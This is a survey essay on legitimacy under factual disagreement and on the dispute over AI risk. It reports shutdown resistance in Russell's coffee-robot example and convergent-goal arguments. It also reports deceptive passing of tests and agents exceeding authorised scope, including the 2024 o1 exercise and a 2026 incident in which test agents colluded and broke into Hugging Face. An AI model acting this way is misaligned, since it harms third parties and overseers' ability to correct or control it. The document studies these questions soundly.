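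Jones found that several board members had lied about their motives, which made the case easier. Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, considers a harder case in which everyone is sincere. A society has to choose a policy, and the best choice depends on whether a factual claim is true. One large group, the Affirmers, believes the claim, and another, the Deniers, rejects it. They have the same relevant values and have shared their evidence with each other for years. Each group has a theory that explains how the other can seem rational and still be badly wrong.

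Real disputes usually involve values too, but some are close to purely factual. Kappel cites a 2014 survey in which 35 per cent of Americans said there was no solid evidence of global climate change. In a 2010 European survey, 59 per cent disagreed that genetically modified food was safe for them and their families, although no regulator or scientific study had documented a risk.

Kappel holds that calling a policy legitimate should give people who think it wrong a reason to respect it anyway. Legitimacy must therefore differ from rightness, and people must be able to recognise it even when they disagree about what is right. He examines several features that might make a policy legitimate in such cases and finds that none meets these requirements. If a policy is legitimate when it follows the best evidence, for example, the Deniers will say that the policy doesn't, so the two groups will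 disagree about legitimacy as well. If a majority vote is enough, both groups can see who won, but the majority could then impose a policy based on any factual mistake. Leaving emissions unregulated doesn't avoid the problem, because that is also a choice with consequences.

*Why the Facts Matter to Public Justification* (2015) argues that factual disagreement threatens public justification as much as moral disagreement does. Because theories of public justification usually require unanimity, it draws the more drastic conclusion that we should give up public justification as a goal. But Rawls can soften the problem, since he applies the test of legitimacy first to the constitution and only indirectly to particular laws. Deniers may accept a system of elections and courts that they expect to correct its mistakes, even when they think it has just made one. This gives them a reason to obey the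 law, but not a reason to think anyone has justified it to them.

### Treating the rejection as unreasonable

One response is that the state owes justification only to reasonable citizens, and that people who reject overwhelming evidence are not reasonable. *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification* (Bellolio, 2025) attributes versions of this view to several philosophers. Brian Barry compared equal time for creationism to giving astrologers half of the government's astronomy budget.

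This response suits people who don't care how anyone finds out the truth. In *Public Deliberation, Public Reason and Concern for Truth*, Weithman gives the example of the television host Laura Ingraham. When no clinical trials supported a claim, she joked that scientists would demand a trial to find out the colour of the sky. He thinks contempt for the methods of finding truth undermines the conditions for public deliberation.

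It is harder to call a sincere creationist unreasonable. For Rawls, being reasonable is largely a matter of offering others fair terms and keeping to them, and a creationist can do this. The burdens of judgment also apply to facts, since evidence can be complicated and people's experiences affect how they assess it. Bellolio adds that factual beliefs can be central to a religion, as when St Paul wrote that Christian faith is vain if Christ did not rise. And if everyone who rejects the scientific evidence is unreasonable, then the state owed most of the Europeans surveyed no justification for its policy on genetically modified food.

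Bellolio concludes that liberals have a duty to justify the factual claims behind coercive laws, but leaves open what kind of justification would meet it. The duty is easier to accept if it requires explaining the evidence rather than winning everyone's agreement. Jones arguably met it in Dover with a 139-page opinion that went through the biological arguments. In *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021), Kappel defends relying on science even when apparently sincere, rational and well-informed citizens object.

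### Choosing methods without knowing your place

Lynch thinks nobody can defend the most basic epistemic principles without circularity, but in *In Praise of Reason* (2012) he offers a practical defence of some methods. Adapting a thought experiment from Rawls, he describes people who are about to move to a new world and must decide which methods its institutions will use to settle questions of fact. They don't know what education, religion or social position they will have there. Lynch argues that it would be in their interest to choose methods that anyone can repeat, that work on many kinds of question, and that most people can use and check. If they chose to rely on a sacred text, they might find themselves under the authority of people who interpret a different one.

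This gives the creationist a reason he can appreciate, since his own religion could be in the minority elsewhere, but no reason to think that the Earth is old. Politics may require only that he accept geology as the basis for the school syllabus, which he could do while still believing in a young Earth.

But a creationist may refuse to play Lynch's game. Lynch asks him to choose as if he didn't know that the Bible is true, but he thinks he does know this, and that people's salvation depends on it. Lynch's conditions also fit looking and counting better than they fit modern science. A parent in Dover can't date a rock at home and has to trust a laboratory. Lynch could reply that anyone, including a creationist, can train as a geologist and repeat the measurement, while nobody can train to receive a prophet's revelation.

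### Supporting a rule for different reasons

In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus holds that citizens don't need to share reasons for a moral rule. The rule is justified if each person has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. For example, a biologist may want intelligent design kept out of science lessons because she thinks it is bad science, while a Baptist may want the same because he doesn't trust officials to teach his children about God. At the Dover trial, the theologian John Haught testified for the parents who opposed teaching intelligent design in science classes.

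This approach avoids arguments about whose standards are correct, but it gives people a veto. If Deniers think that a tax on emissions is worse than no tax, the tax isn't justified to them, however strong the evidence for climate change. Gaus accepted that his view tends to favour limited government. In education it might favour letting parents choose between schools, some of which would teach that the Earth is 6,000 years old. The two sides could then educate their children separately, but those children would still grow up to vote on the same laws.

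Badano and Bonotti require reasons to be *accessible*, which means that others can assess them by shared standards even without accepting the reasons themselves. They reject the weaker condition that others need only understand why something is a reason for the person who offers it. They argue that scientific reasons are accessible. Their argument helps with citizens who doubt a particular finding, but not with those who reject the standards for assessing it.

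### Compromise without shared justification

People can also accept a policy that neither side thinks is right, because they would lose more by continuing to fight. Parliaments often settle budgets this way. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* that deep moral disputes are harder to settle like this. They imagine a country divided over a traditional practice called Treginda, which they deliberately never describe. The country must either permit or ban the practice, since having no policy amounts to one or the other. Each side may see a compromise as a betrayal of its principles. A law may not end the dispute, although the dispute may fade over a generation.

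The statement in Dover looked like a compromise, because pupils would still learn about evolution and creationists would get a minute of class time for doubts about it. The science teachers refused to read it, so administrators read it instead. The two sides couldn't compromise on the facts, any more than a geologist and a creationist could agree to teach that the Earth is two billion years old. They could have compromised on related questions, such as whether pupils may discuss intelligent design in a religion class, or whether an exam asks what biologists think or what the pupil believes. Jones left room for this, saying that people should continue to study and debate intelligent design and ruling only against teaching it as an alternative to evolution in science classes.

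Rawls's objection to a truce applies here too, since a compromise may last only as long as neither side can win outright. But he also thought a truce could gradually become a consensus, as people who had accepted it out of necessity came to value it.

### Whether public reason is one more framework

Critics object that public reason has framework propositions of its own, such as the claims that citizens are free and equal and that power requires reasons others could accept. People who want the law to follow the whole truth as they see it will reject these. Rawls agrees, and writes that political liberalism "does not engage those who think this way". His definition of a reasonable citizen also includes a commitment to fair terms that others can accept, so reasonable citizens can be expected to accept public reason. Defending public reason by appeal to their acceptance is circular in much the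 same way as defending observation by relying on observation.

Jonathan Quong replies in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) that the theory is meant to work out what people who already accept freedom and equality owe each other when they disagree about religion and morality, not to convert people who reject those values. Defenders can add that public reason requires relatively little, because nobody has to give up a belief. Its critics often rely on similar principles. Morris defended equal time by appealing to fairness and civil rights, so he had some reason to accept limits on what his own side could impose when it was in the majority.

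These replies work better for fairness than for science. People can agree on fair terms of cooperation and still disagree about what counts as evidence, and Tereza Křepelová argues that philosophers of science have no agreed justification for giving science priority in public reason. Still, the state has to act on some standard. It can let every church hold its own services, but engineers have to build a dam according to one theory of how much water it will hold back. Citizens who reject the standard can still ask for an explanation and campaign to change the policy.

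### Pluralism in AI alignment

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, face a version of Rawls's problem because a single system may serve people with conflicting values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel argues that they should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral differences, instead of identifying the true moral theory. He considers three ways to find such principles: an overlapping consensus on human rights, a choice by people who don't know their place in society, and democratic methods of combining opinions. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues go further and reject the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people would agree under ideal conditions.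 They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They reject it for facts as well as values because they think rules for judging evidence vary between cultures. They propose that AI systems should adapt to their context and to continuing feedback, that communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, and that several overlapping authorities should govern the systems.

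Critics object that some norms should not vary. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that people often reward flattery and comfortable falsehoods, so every system should meet a floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different values above it. A creationist community might want an AI tutor that teaches a young Earth, and this floor would forbid it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Rawls's later work to argue that a system should keep disagreements visible instead of echoing the user. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that no single system can be fairly aligned with many parties at once. Leibo and colleagues distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from clashes of worldviews, which is hard to reconcile with their treating facts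 and values alike. Kazeev and Phan face the same difficulty that Rawls had with uncontroversial science. They would check accuracy against external benchmarks such as forecasting scores, but in a dispute like the one in Dover, somebody would still have to decide which claims about the past count as established.

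## Rival pictures of intelligence and optimization in the AI risk dispute

Some people in the dispute over AI risk appeal to public reason themselves. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to measures such as licences for building certain AI models. One of their reasons is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Here the belief is that AI systems may become so capable that people lose control of them, perhaps fatally for everyone. Kappel's point about emissions applies here too, since a government that leaves AI alone because it doubts the danger is also acting on a controversial belief.

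Narayanan and Kapoor describe the dispute as a clash of worldviews. They use the term for a set of mutually supporting assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and perhaps values, which is very close to a framework. They doubt that evidence will settle the differences. Three worldviews have been especially influential, and they differ over what intelligence is and which past cases AI resembles.

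### Intelligence as the power to steer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have long warned about advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they treat intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards particular outcomes. A chess program can do this on a board, and people can do it almost everywhere. A machine might do it far better than people, and might steer towards any outcome, because skill at reaching outcomes doesn't determine which outcomes one prefers.

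They say that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers start with billions of numbers and use a procedure called gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the system's score. The engineers understand the procedure, but not why the finished numbers produce the behaviour they do.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured a taste for sweet food because sugar supplies energy, which helped people survive and spread their genes. People now make sweeteners such as sucralose, which supply almost no energy. Someone who knew only that natural selection rewards the spread of genes would not have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar gap between what developers reward and what an AI ends up pursuing. They don't claim to know what it will pursue or how it will win, but they expect it to win, just as a beginner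 playing a chess champion can predict the result but not the moves.

They give little weight to the good behaviour of current systems. An AI too weak to overpower people has reason to cooperate whatever its goals, so good behaviour is about as likely if those goals are dangerous as if they are not. They rely more on evolution, on reasoning about what any very capable planner would do, and on cases of AI systems doing things nobody intended.

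This makes their view hard to test before the danger arrives. Yudkowsky has named a few events that would fit a rival's expectations better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Both would be slow to happen, so their absence so far is weak evidence.

### Dispositions as products of training

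Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, also takes the danger seriously, and in 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. But he expects AI to improve gradually enough that people can learn about stronger systems by studying weaker ones. In a 2018 essay, he defined a slow take-off as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

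People who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities often point out that humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans have been to the moon. Christiano replies that natural selection wasn't selecting for the ability to build technology, so a small change could happen to increase that ability greatly. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expects a system that transforms the economy to follow one that is nearly as good.

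Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine learning researchers, are much more optimistic. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent. In their view, a system learns both its abilities and its inclinations from data, so the behaviour of trained networks is the best guide to future systems. They think evolution is a poor comparison because it shaped brains only indirectly, through genes, whereas gradient descent changes the network itself. Developers can also read every number in a network, run it as often as they like and adjust it, which nobody can do with a human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can read these numbers without understanding them, just as someone can read a baby's DNA without knowing what the child will think.

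Belrose and Pope's evidential standard is clearest in their 2024 essay on counting arguments. Some people had argued that training will probably produce an AI that feigns good behaviour, because many more possible goals would lead it to feign than to behave well sincerely. Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a question with a known answer. Many more possible networks memorise their training examples and fail on new ones than learn the underlying pattern, yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. Because this reasoning gives the wrong answer in a case people can check, Belrose and Pope don't trust it for predictions that people can't check.

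This is a strong objection to counting arguments, and it resembles the tests on known cases that helped doctors and mathematicians accept new methods. But it doesn't show that networks learn the goals their developers intend. If a system's behavior was well established in tests but broke down when the system became more capable, that would be evidence against Belrose and Pope. A large jump in ability in an area where many people were already working hard would count against Christiano.

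### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the word "intelligence" where they can. They think it has no clear meaning as a scale for ranking species and machines, and that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another tool, so the useful comparison is between AI and people using AI.

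Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies as their reference class. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly 40 years before productivity figures showed much benefit, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. The AI system AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, but driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy as thoroughly as electricity did, at about the same pace.

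Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think adoption is better evidence of AI's impact than test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam, but they say this reveals little about whether it could practise law. They also cite a study that found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

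They also reject the probabilities that others give for an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but they say AI risk has neither a useful reference class nor a precise model. This is in tension with their own use of electricity and the internet as precedents for AI. They could reply that past technologies are evidence of how quickly new ones usually spread, but not of how often they destroy humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept even the comparison about speed, since they don't think a system that can outwit its users belongs in the same class as electricity or the internet.

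Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that the category serves to give such risks lower priority. The asteroid example supports this objection to some extent, because astronomers didn't set the asteroid aside while the figure was 2 per cent.

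Very rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work would be evidence against the normal-technology picture. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* says these predictions are already false or soon will be. Hackenburg's finding that AI systems far outdid professional canvassers at raising donations seems to support that claim about persuasion. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give willingly. Their prediction about persuasion survives, but researchers can hardly test what is left of it ethically, because they can't try to talk people into serious harm.

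Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if its capabilities improve quickly, so neither a disappointing release nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about it. Many readers warmed to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says that these readers may have misunderstood it.

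The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people can build limits into AI systems, but for different reasons. He expects machines to surpass people eventually, though not through language models. In 2022 he proposed a different design, in which a system plans its actions to satisfy objectives that its builders have fixed. He compares making AI safe to making jet engines safe, which engineers did by refining the design. If LeCun is right that capable systems will work like this, the gap that worries Yudkowsky and Soares may be much smaller. Whether he is right is largely an engineering question that ordinary evidence can answer.

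### The argument for convergent goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things. The version that matters for AI risk has five steps:

1. Developers will build agents that plan over long periods to bring about outcomes.
2. The agents' goals will differ from the ones their developers intended.
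3. For almost any goal, an agent will do better if it keeps running and has more resources.
4. A capable agent will therefore resist attempts to switch it off, and will gather resources, including ones that people need.
5. If the agent is more capable than the people who oppose it, it will succeed.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the third step with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and that it can disable its switch. The probability that it delivers the coffee is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. The robot will therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death.

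LeCun, who debated this with Russell in 2019, answered that builders would put safeguards into the robot's objective. If disabling the switch gains the robot 0.01 coffees but carries a penalty of 0.02, it leaves the switch alone. But the penalty has to grow with what the robot stands to lose. Suppose it has to fetch one coffee a day for 1,000 days, with a 0.1 per cent chance each day that someone switches it off for good. On average it would deliver about 632 coffees. Disabling the switch would add about 368, so a penalty of 0.02 would not deter it. Builders would also have to cover every other way of avoiding the switch. LeCun's answer is therefore sound for short, limited tasks and weaker for agents with long-term goals.

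Yudkowsky and Soares accept all five steps. They think training a system to succeed at many hard tasks will make it plan and persist, whether or not anyone asks for this. They judge such claims by reasoning about what an ideal planner would do, assuming that more capable systems come closer to being one.

Belrose and Pope reject the second step and the move from the third to the fourth. A strategy's usefulness for a goal doesn't show that training will produce a system that uses it. A related dispute concerns a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a large class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps the agent's options open, which often means staying switched on. Turner has since argued that training doesn't generally produce systems that pursue reward in the way people assume. Christiano, whose position lies between these, thinks such behaviour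 is a real possibility and that experiments on weaker systems can show how likely it is and which training methods reduce it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they object to the fifth step's assumption that a capable system will be in a position to take power. If a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has done well with less, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that takes instructions too literally to fail long before it controls anything important.

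One reply is that a capable system with dangerous goals would pass the early tests on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor think deception is an engineering problem, and that developers have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals. The disagreement is then about how strongly a pass supports safety. Suppose a safe system passes 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous one passes only 5 per cent of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of safety. If the dangerous one is clever enough to pass as often as the safe one, the ratio is 1. Researchers can narrow the disagreement by building deceptive systems and seeing whether colleagues catch them. Yudkowsky and Soares would still doubt that the results apply to a system much cleverer than its examiners.

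### The mathematics olympiad forecasts

In a long online exchange in November 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into forecasts. They found few near-term events to which they gave clearly different probabilities. The exception was the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms, which covered any AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest.

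| Forecast | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI can win a gold medal under the contest's time limits | Under 8% | Over 16% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| An AI can solve the single hardest problem | Under 4% | No figure given | No announced system did so |

Under the terms, "hardest" meant problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In either case it meant problem 3. The second exception applied in 2024, so only problem 3 counted, and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. AlphaProof also took up to three days on some problems, far beyond the contest's time limits.

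On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached the gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, reproduced in Willison's (2025) *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* recounts that Google DeepMind announced a gold medal the following Monday. Both systems solved all six problems except problem 6. A commenter on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had said they would judge the bet by whether there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had answered enough questions fully correctly. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed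 the result.

Christiano had said in advance how much this should matter. Yudkowsky had given the event a probability of 16 per cent and Christiano 8 per cent, so the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour was 2. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only 92/84, or about 1.1. Someone who had thought Christiano 20 times as likely to be right should now think him 10 times as likely, and it would take four more results like this to put Yudkowsky ahead. One commenter thought even a factor of 2 was far too much, because neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another commenter had said 30 per cent, and the result favoured that forecast over Yudkowsky's almost as strongly as it favoured Yudkowsky's over Christiano's.

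Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard take-off, a sudden jump in AI's power, from 30 to 50 per cent, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He reasoned that a gold would suggest that progress depends on how much effort people put into a problem, and not on machine learning improving smoothly as it scales up. But OpenAI said its model used general-purpose methods and wasn't built for mathematics contests, which weakens that inference. Progress from a silver-medal score in 2024 to gold in 2025 doesn't look much like a sudden jump either.

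The bet was a poor test of the two pictures, as Christiano had warned. He said it had little bearing on "deep facts about intelligence" or on whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. After the result, a commenter admitted losing track of which models had produced the disagreement. In the same discussion Christiano had written that worldviews don't usually "get falsified so much as modestly undermined". Bayes' rule produces such modest updates when people with different frameworks assign similar probabilities to almost everything they can observe in the near future.

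### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research group METR, which grew out of an organisation Christiano founded, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them.

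Yudkowsky and Soares had already interpreted a smaller case in their book. In 2024, OpenAI set its o1 model a hacking exercise, but the program it was supposed to attack wasn't running. The model found a way to start the program from outside and get the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares think this shows how training for success produces systems that keep trying until they reach their goal. OpenAI's report described the behaviour as benign but said it reflected elements of convergent goals, since the model had gathered more resources when its first route failed. The 2026 break-in fits the same interpretation on a larger scale, with a real company as the victim.

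It also fits much of what Belrose and Pope say. If training rewards high scores, one would expect systems to pay attention to the scoring, and no hidden goal is needed to explain it. Their position implies that better training should remove the habit, so it would be evidence for them if retrained agents dropped it in new situations as well. If the agents behave well only when someone appears to be watching, that is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. Christiano's approach depends on warnings like this one, which come from systems too weak to do lasting damage.

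The incident partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's picture and partly undermines it. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved a new model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is roughly the "shutdown and redesign" they predicted for the robot in the shop. But they expected faults to show up in early tests, where mistakes do little harm, and here the test itself harmed an outsider. OpenAI then reported that another agent had got past its network controls on 20 September, so the redesign hadn't solved the problem.

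Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 comments on AI hacking deal mainly with people who misuse it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years, and that free access to these tools helped defenders. They admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and want governments to fund their protection instead of restricting AI models. They are answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's effect on jobs but thinks AI's risks are abnormal. Thompson's position is a problem for the idea that people must accept or reject a worldview as a whole. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* allows for such a position, since Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about the economy and about safety overlap little and people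 can coherently accept one set without the other. Yet it warns that anyone who mixes their view with its main rival may end up with an inconsistent one.

### What the opposing authors agree on

That rival is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. *AI 2027* shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's concern. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides of the rivalry spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none. Three of the scenario's writers then joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement that the researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

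The two sides use "strong AGI" to mean AI systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until such systems exist, and that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be. They expect strong AGI to arrive after 2028, and the three *AI 2027* authors give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides also agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

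They also agree on a good deal of policy. They say nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and that current systems shouldn't have autonomous control over critical infrastructure. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and governments to build the expertise to follow developments in AI. They think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, but that a rapid, secret increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

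The two sides give different reasons for some of these beliefs. Both think that AI systems may match or beat experts on most existing tests, including the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, perhaps by 2027 or 2028. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on its standard version of ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9 per cent with a setup that used OpenAI's own memory features. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think such scores show that a job is easy to automate, and they expect people to outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* treats some tests as important evidence of how close AI is to doing AI research. Since both sides made the prediction that has largely come true on ARC-AGI-3, the result doesn't favour either.

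Another shared prediction is already in doubt. According to the Asterisk statement, AI systems in early 2029 will probably not be able to discover new science independently. The proofs that OpenAI published in 2026 may already contradict this, depending on whether mathematics counts as science and how much human help "independently" allows. If AI does make such discoveries well before 2029, both sides will have been too cautious, but the result will be easier to reconcile with *AI 2027*.

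The two sides disagree most about what limits AI's progress. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI would still have to learn from the real world, and only as fast as people let it. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considers self-improvement a crux, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not, because they think it wouldn't remove the main obstacles. The two sides also talked past each other about forecasting. Alexander argued that evolution is unlikely to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had been discussing trained teams with computers, whose abilities don't depend on biology.

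These are differences in framework, but each side can say what would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade. They also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. *AI 2027* has moved its median dates back from 2028 and 2031 since publication, partly in response to events. The dispute is resolvable by Melchior's test, because both sides accept waiting as a method. But waiting is of little use to a government that has to decide now whether to license AI models, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody will be left to learn the result. Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team are therefore trying to design measurements that would show sooner which of their predicted futures is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor are working on an early-warning system for when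 AI agents become able to do work that could transform particular industries.

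## What studies of the AI risk dispute have found

Narayanan and Kapoor compared forecasts with the *AI 2027* team. Other researchers have studied the dispute by arranging debates between opponents, surveying AI experts and analysing recorded interviews. Opponents who disagree about facts should be able to name events that would bring them closer together, but those who disagree about which kinds of reasoning count may see the same events and still draw different conclusions.

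### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the probability of various threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025).

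Some readers suspected that the two sides had argued too little or misunderstood each other. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mainly safety researchers. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that leaves the world with fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years.

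Over eight weeks, the participants debated on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls with opponents, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read essays on the dangers of AI and questioned experts, including some from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The arguments had even less effect than these small changes suggest, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they had done so because governments or the public were responding to AI better than they had expected. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the groups still disagreed. At the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely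 matched what the other group had written for itself.

The final medians are odds of 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, so the concerned group's odds were about 208 times the sceptics'. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208 would take the median sceptic to 20 per cent. The gap is large, but Clara's odds were 999 times Hugo's, and 20 favourable opinions were enough to bring their estimates together. The gap between the groups' medians also depends heavily on the question.

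| Question | Concerned | Sceptical | Concerned odds ÷ sceptical odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 0.8 |

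The very bad outcomes in the third row include extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The two groups therefore agree that powerful AI is coming and that it may well go badly, but disagree about how soon and how completely. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. These disagreements are factual, though nobody will be able to check most of them for decades.

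The participants' lack of movement is less surprising given how the institute chose them. It wanted people who disagreed strongly, and it picked sceptics who had given AI extinction less than a 1 per cent chance in the 2022 tournament, where four months of discussion had left them unconvinced. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants and approved others. Almost all the sceptics were generalists and all the concerned participants were specialists, so the groups may also have differed because of their professions and social circles.

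On other subjects too, opponents who work together often change their minds only a little. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked 29 scholars who had done joint studies with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and most of the rest said it was complicated. All 29 came from finished or nearly finished projects, so the results may be too optimistic about joint studies in general.

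### Long arguments and demonstrations

The sceptics tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for forecasting. One concerned participant summarised their view by saying that such arguments often turn out to be wrong. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on them.

Each group also thought that the outcome the other expected would need many things to happen together. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 25 per cent chance given the ones before. The chance of all five is about 0.1 per cent. If avoiding a catastrophe instead requires five things to go right, each with a 95 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 23 per cent. These figures are close to the two groups' starting medians. Both calculations are correct, but the first treats survival as the default and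 the second treats catastrophe as the default.

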